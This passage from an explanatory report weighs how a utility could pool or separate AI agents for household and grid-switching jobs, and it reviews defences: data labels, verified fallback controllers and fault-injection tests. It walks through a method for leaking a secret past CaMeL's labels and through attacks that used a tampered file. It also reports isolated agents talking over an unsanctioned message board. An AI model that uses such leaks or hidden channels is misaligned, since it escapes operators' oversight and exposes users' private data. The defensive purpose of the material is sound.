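| Separate deployment, same weights | 5% | 51 | 1.0 |
| Different model, before adding a protective layer | 1% | 11 | 0.2 |

The protective layer makes more difference than any of these steps. Suppose a simple device on each battery stops the agent from using the last eight hours of charge, and works 99 times out of 100 whatever the agent does. It would cut the fully pooled design's double failures from four a year to 0.04. Changing the model and separating everything else, without the device, would leave Fernhill with 0.2 a year. Adding the device to those changes would cut the figure to about 0.002. But the device helps the pooled design only if the agent can't change the device's settings, and an agent with one login for everything might well be able to.

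The result also depends heavily on the share of failures assigned to the weights. If the weights caused 20 failures in 100 instead of four, the separate deployment would leave 4.2 double failures a year instead of one. The studies of shared errors mostly compared models on the same task, so they give little guidance on how often one flaw would affect two different tasks.

The estimate also leaves out the repair crew. A switching mistake can kill a crew member without any second failure, so running the battery on a different model doesn't protect the crew. They need a better planner or a protective layer on the switches.

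### Labels that follow the data

Even in its own partition, the switching job has to read contractors' requests, which an attacker could tamper with. Information-flow control limits what such text can influence. The software labels each piece of data with its source, and anything computed from the data inherits the label. If Fernhill labels a contractor's email "untrusted", the line number the agent takes from it is also untrusted, and so is any plan that uses that number. The tool that opens feeders rejects untrusted input, so the plan can't proceed until someone approves it.

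*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines CaMeL, a leading system that combines such labels with two models. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing any untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but can only return values, such as a date, and cannot call tools. This design would probably have stopped the calendar invitation that switched on a boiler, because a program for listing the week's events has no step that controls a boiler.

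Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak out of CaMeL. One of them, adapted to the man's battery, works like this:

1. A program sets two markers, A and B, to "yes".
2. If the home has a breathing machine, which is a secret, the program changes A to "no".
3. If A is still "yes", it changes B to "no".
4. If B is still "yes", it sends the grid operator a message.

In a home with a breathing machine, A becomes "no" and gets the label "secret". The program then skips step 3, so B stays "yes" and never gets a label. CaMeL lets the message go out, and the operator can infer that the home has a breathing machine. This leak happens because CaMeL labels only the changes a program makes, even though a skipped change can reveal just as much.

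To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a noninterference theorem about it. Under the theorem, if two runs start with the same trusted data but different untrusted text, the difference in text can't change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The leak through this exception is limited. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one text and 4% with the other, the distributions of visible results can differ by at most the average, 3 percentage points. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the software that runs the agent.

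Strict labels would stop an agent from doing some useful jobs, such as paying a bill whose details arrive in a file. LLMbda therefore has a command, called endorsement, for treating untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues tried it on 16 simulated banking tasks, each run three times. Their agent, using GPT-5.2, completed 36 of the 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its security policies off and 18 with them on.

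Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs under attack across three models. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had changed the file. A contractor's altered list of outages would cause the same problem for Fernhill. If the agent endorses the list, the theorem no longer protects against what is in it. Labels also don't help with errors in the weights, since a model can make a wrong plan from entirely trusted data.

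Fernhill could make endorsement safer by limiting it to one detail at a time. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that checks who has authority over each part of an action. At Fernhill, a contractor's email could supply a line number, after a check that the line exists and belongs to that contractor's job. The email couldn't determine whether the command was "open" or "close", mark the plan as approved or trigger a second attempt. In 400 tests on software projects, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting past the gate, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks. Zero in 400 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

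### A simple controller that can overrule the agent

The protective device on the battery is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can overrule a complex, unverified one. Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified component stops it from adding, deleting or changing any items. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

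Controlling equipment is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a command is the right one. But the system may be able to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the system allows the command, and otherwise the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the second can handle.

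The man's battery needs a reserve of 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to run his breathing machine for eight hours. If the battery can discharge at up to 3 kilowatts and the device checks it every ten minutes, up to 0.5 kWh can drain between checks. The device therefore has to stop the agent from selling power when the charge falls to 2.9 kWh. If it waited until 2.4 kWh, part of the reserve might already be gone.

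Sha lists three properties engineers must verify: the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and the simple part keeps working through the expected faults. The battery device would lack the first property if the agent could update the device's software.

The approach also has some experimental support. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) used it on mobile robots that follow a path. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. They acknowledge that the complex controller can operate only where the engineers have proved the simple one can recover. A cautious proof therefore leaves the complex controller little freedom.

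Feeder switching doesn't have such an easy fallback. A battery can stop selling power, but a network may have no state that is safe for everyone. Leaving a switch open might keep a hospital without power, and closing it might electrocute a crew working on the line. A reasonable fallback is to leave the switches as they are and call the dispatcher. That works well for planned maintenance, but much less well in a storm, when the dispatcher is already overloaded.

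An agent can also get stuck without giving a dangerous command. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes agents that calculated an average correctly, then kept recalculating it until they ran out of turns. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o, so current models may do this less. Fernhill would still want a timer that calls the dispatcher if a plan is late.

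### Why a check needs to know the state of the line

The protective layer can't tell from a switching command's wording whether it is safe. "Close switch 7" is routine when the line is clear but could kill someone when a crew is working on it. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested language models on this problem with commands for factory equipment. For example, a machine may speed up to 100 revolutions a minute if its safety light beam is clear, but not if someone's arm is blocking it.

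The test has 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same command, but the state of the equipment makes it safe in one and unsafe in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart. If it allows the command with probability *p*, it is right about the safe case with probability *p* and about the unsafe case with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it gets one of the two right, whatever *p* is.

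None of the four models reliably distinguished the cases in each pair when given only the command, or the command and the safety rules. One model refused everything and was right in 66% of a larger set of 50 cases, while another allowed everything and was right in 34%. Their scores differed only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe, and neither model got any pair right.

When the researchers added the state of the equipment, the largest model got 13 of the 15 pairs right and the others got 11, 4 and 0. A program that applied the rules was guaranteed to get all 15, because the same rules defined the correct answers. The models were small, with at most 24 billion weights, so the test is weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with the same information, though no model could answer reliably without it.

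Fernhill's protective layer therefore needs a record of which lines have crews on them, from a source the agent can't edit. It also has to check that record immediately before a switch closes. If it approves "close switch 7" at 2:00 p.m. and the switch closes at 2:05, a crew may have started work in between. The researchers gave their models complete and current information, which a control room may not have in a storm.

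### Agents that only advise

A more cautious approach is to give the agent no control over equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for process plants. The model proposes an action, and separate software either accepts it or returns it with a reason. After a fixed number of rejections, a conventional safety procedure takes over.

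The checking software can apply rules or run a simulation. For Fernhill, rules would quickly catch a plan that names a nonexistent switch, but they might miss a formally valid plan that sends too much current through a neighbouring feeder. A simulation of the network could reveal that problem, but simulations take longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts.

Accepted proposals can go straight to the equipment or to a person. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory agent may explain and recommend checks. A supervised agent may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. An agent with constrained autonomy may propose actions within fixed limits. An agent can't raise its own level by claiming urgency. Fernhill could allow constrained autonomy for appointments, supervise maintenance orders, and keep feeder switching advisory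 until the protective layer has proved reliable.

Misra and colleagues also score the diagnosis and the action separately, because an agent can be right about a fault and still propose something dangerous. An agent might correctly report that a feeder is overloaded, then suggest moving the load onto a line where a crew is working. A proposal that fails any safety check gets no overall score, so a good diagnosis can't make up for it. If the data look doubtful, the right answer may be to wait or ask someone. The method currently covers only two example plants, and neither is a power network.

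A common recommendation is to keep the model in an advisory role, or at least away from fast control. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) favour using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals while a conventional controller keeps the equipment stable. They say the field's main open problem is the general lack of formal proofs that such combinations stay stable. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found gaps in verification, monitoring and human oversight in all four fields they surveyed, including power systems.

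Even if the agent only advises, the protective layer is still useful, because it can stop a mistake that the dispatcher approves.

### Where pooling wins

The most obvious advantage of pooling is shared context. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent updating a customer's address while another keeps using the old one. At Fernhill, a maintenance order might cut the power to the man's street on Thursday morning. An agent that knew about it could charge his battery on Wednesday night and move the carer's visit.

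The grid job could provide most of the benefit without a shared memory by sending just the street, the start time and the end time. Full sharing makes more sense for appointments and medication reminders, because a clinic visit often changes a prescription and both jobs serve the same person. Fernhill would have to hold the appointment booker to level 3, but that may be less work than keeping two sets of medical notes consistent.

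A pooled service also gets fixes sooner. If thousands of households encounter a new prompt injection on Monday, Fernhill can protect the grid operator on Tuesday, while an operator that had frozen its version might wait weeks. One system is easier to monitor than four, since a small security team can learn its normal behaviour and search one set of logs. But a faulty fix would also reach everyone on Tuesday, and a single fault in the monitoring could hide problems across the whole service.

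The strongest argument for a shared agent is the quality of its model. Vyas and colleagues note that cloud services offer the most capable models, and that models run on a plant's own computers reason less well for the same money. Suppose the best shared model makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 switching plans, and a smaller grid-only model does so in five. An operator that needs 1,000 plans a year would then get four more dangerous plans by using the separate model. A protective layer that catches 99% of dangerous plans from either model would reduce the difference to 0.04 a year, but the shared model would still be safer for the crew.

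Pooling the weights is therefore better when the model only drafts and something else makes the final decision. Pooling nearly everything is better when the functions have similar, low criticality and serve the same person. A separate deployment of the strong model would keep its quality and avoid shared outages, so sharing servers as well would mostly just save money. The battery reserve and the final check on a switch are better kept separate, because both are simple enough for ordinary software and sharing them with an agent would save very little.

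### Tests that could show a partition has failed

Fernhill could test its partitions by causing faults in the household job and measuring any effect on the grid job. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers use this method, called fault injection, because many faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can introduce a fault at a chosen point, such as a message between two agents, and record what happens.

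Faults can often spread within a single agent. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the replies that agents received from their tools, and an automated judge concluded that the fault had spread in about half the runs. That figure is an upper limit, because the judge may have wrongly attributed some errors to the fault.

For Fernhill, the main test could run in a simulated control room:

1. Give the grid job 300 recorded switching requests while the household job is idle.
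2. Repeat this without changing anything, to measure how much the plans vary by chance.
3. Run the requests again while the household job loops, reads planted text, uses a tampered tool and sends ten times its normal traffic.
4. Compare the plans, the response times and the number of commands that the protective layer refuses.

If 3% of plans differ between the first two runs and 9% differ when the household job is misbehaving, the partition has probably failed. Finding no such increase proves less. Baig and colleagues point out that passing such trials puts an upper limit on how often a failure happens but doesn't show that it can't happen.

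Other tests can check for leaks. *Securing the Agent* (2026) used three invented customers with 100 documents each and sent 300 queries in which one customer asked for another's material. The leakage rate is the share of such queries that return anything they shouldn't. Fernhill could plant a false note in the household memory that line 12 is out of service, then check whether any switching plan treats the line as out of service.

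These tests have to cover every route to the data. Margalit and colleagues tested a memory service in live use and found that it kept different customers' data apart. But an agent that asked for a note by its ID could read notes meant for other agents at the same customer, because that route didn't enforce the restrictions between agents. The operator fixed the problem during the study. At Fernhill, the same mistake could let the maintenance job read notes meant only for switching.

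Testers should also check whether copies can find a route that nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

Fault injection can't measure how much the shared weights link the two jobs' failures, because the weights can make both jobs fail without anything passing between them. Fernhill could instead give both jobs the same difficult conditions, such as the night the clocks go back, a sensor that stops updating or a user who insists on something false. It could then count how often both fail together and compare that count with the number expected from their separate failure rates. The result could replace the guess that four failures in 100 come from the weights, which is the least certain number in the estimate.
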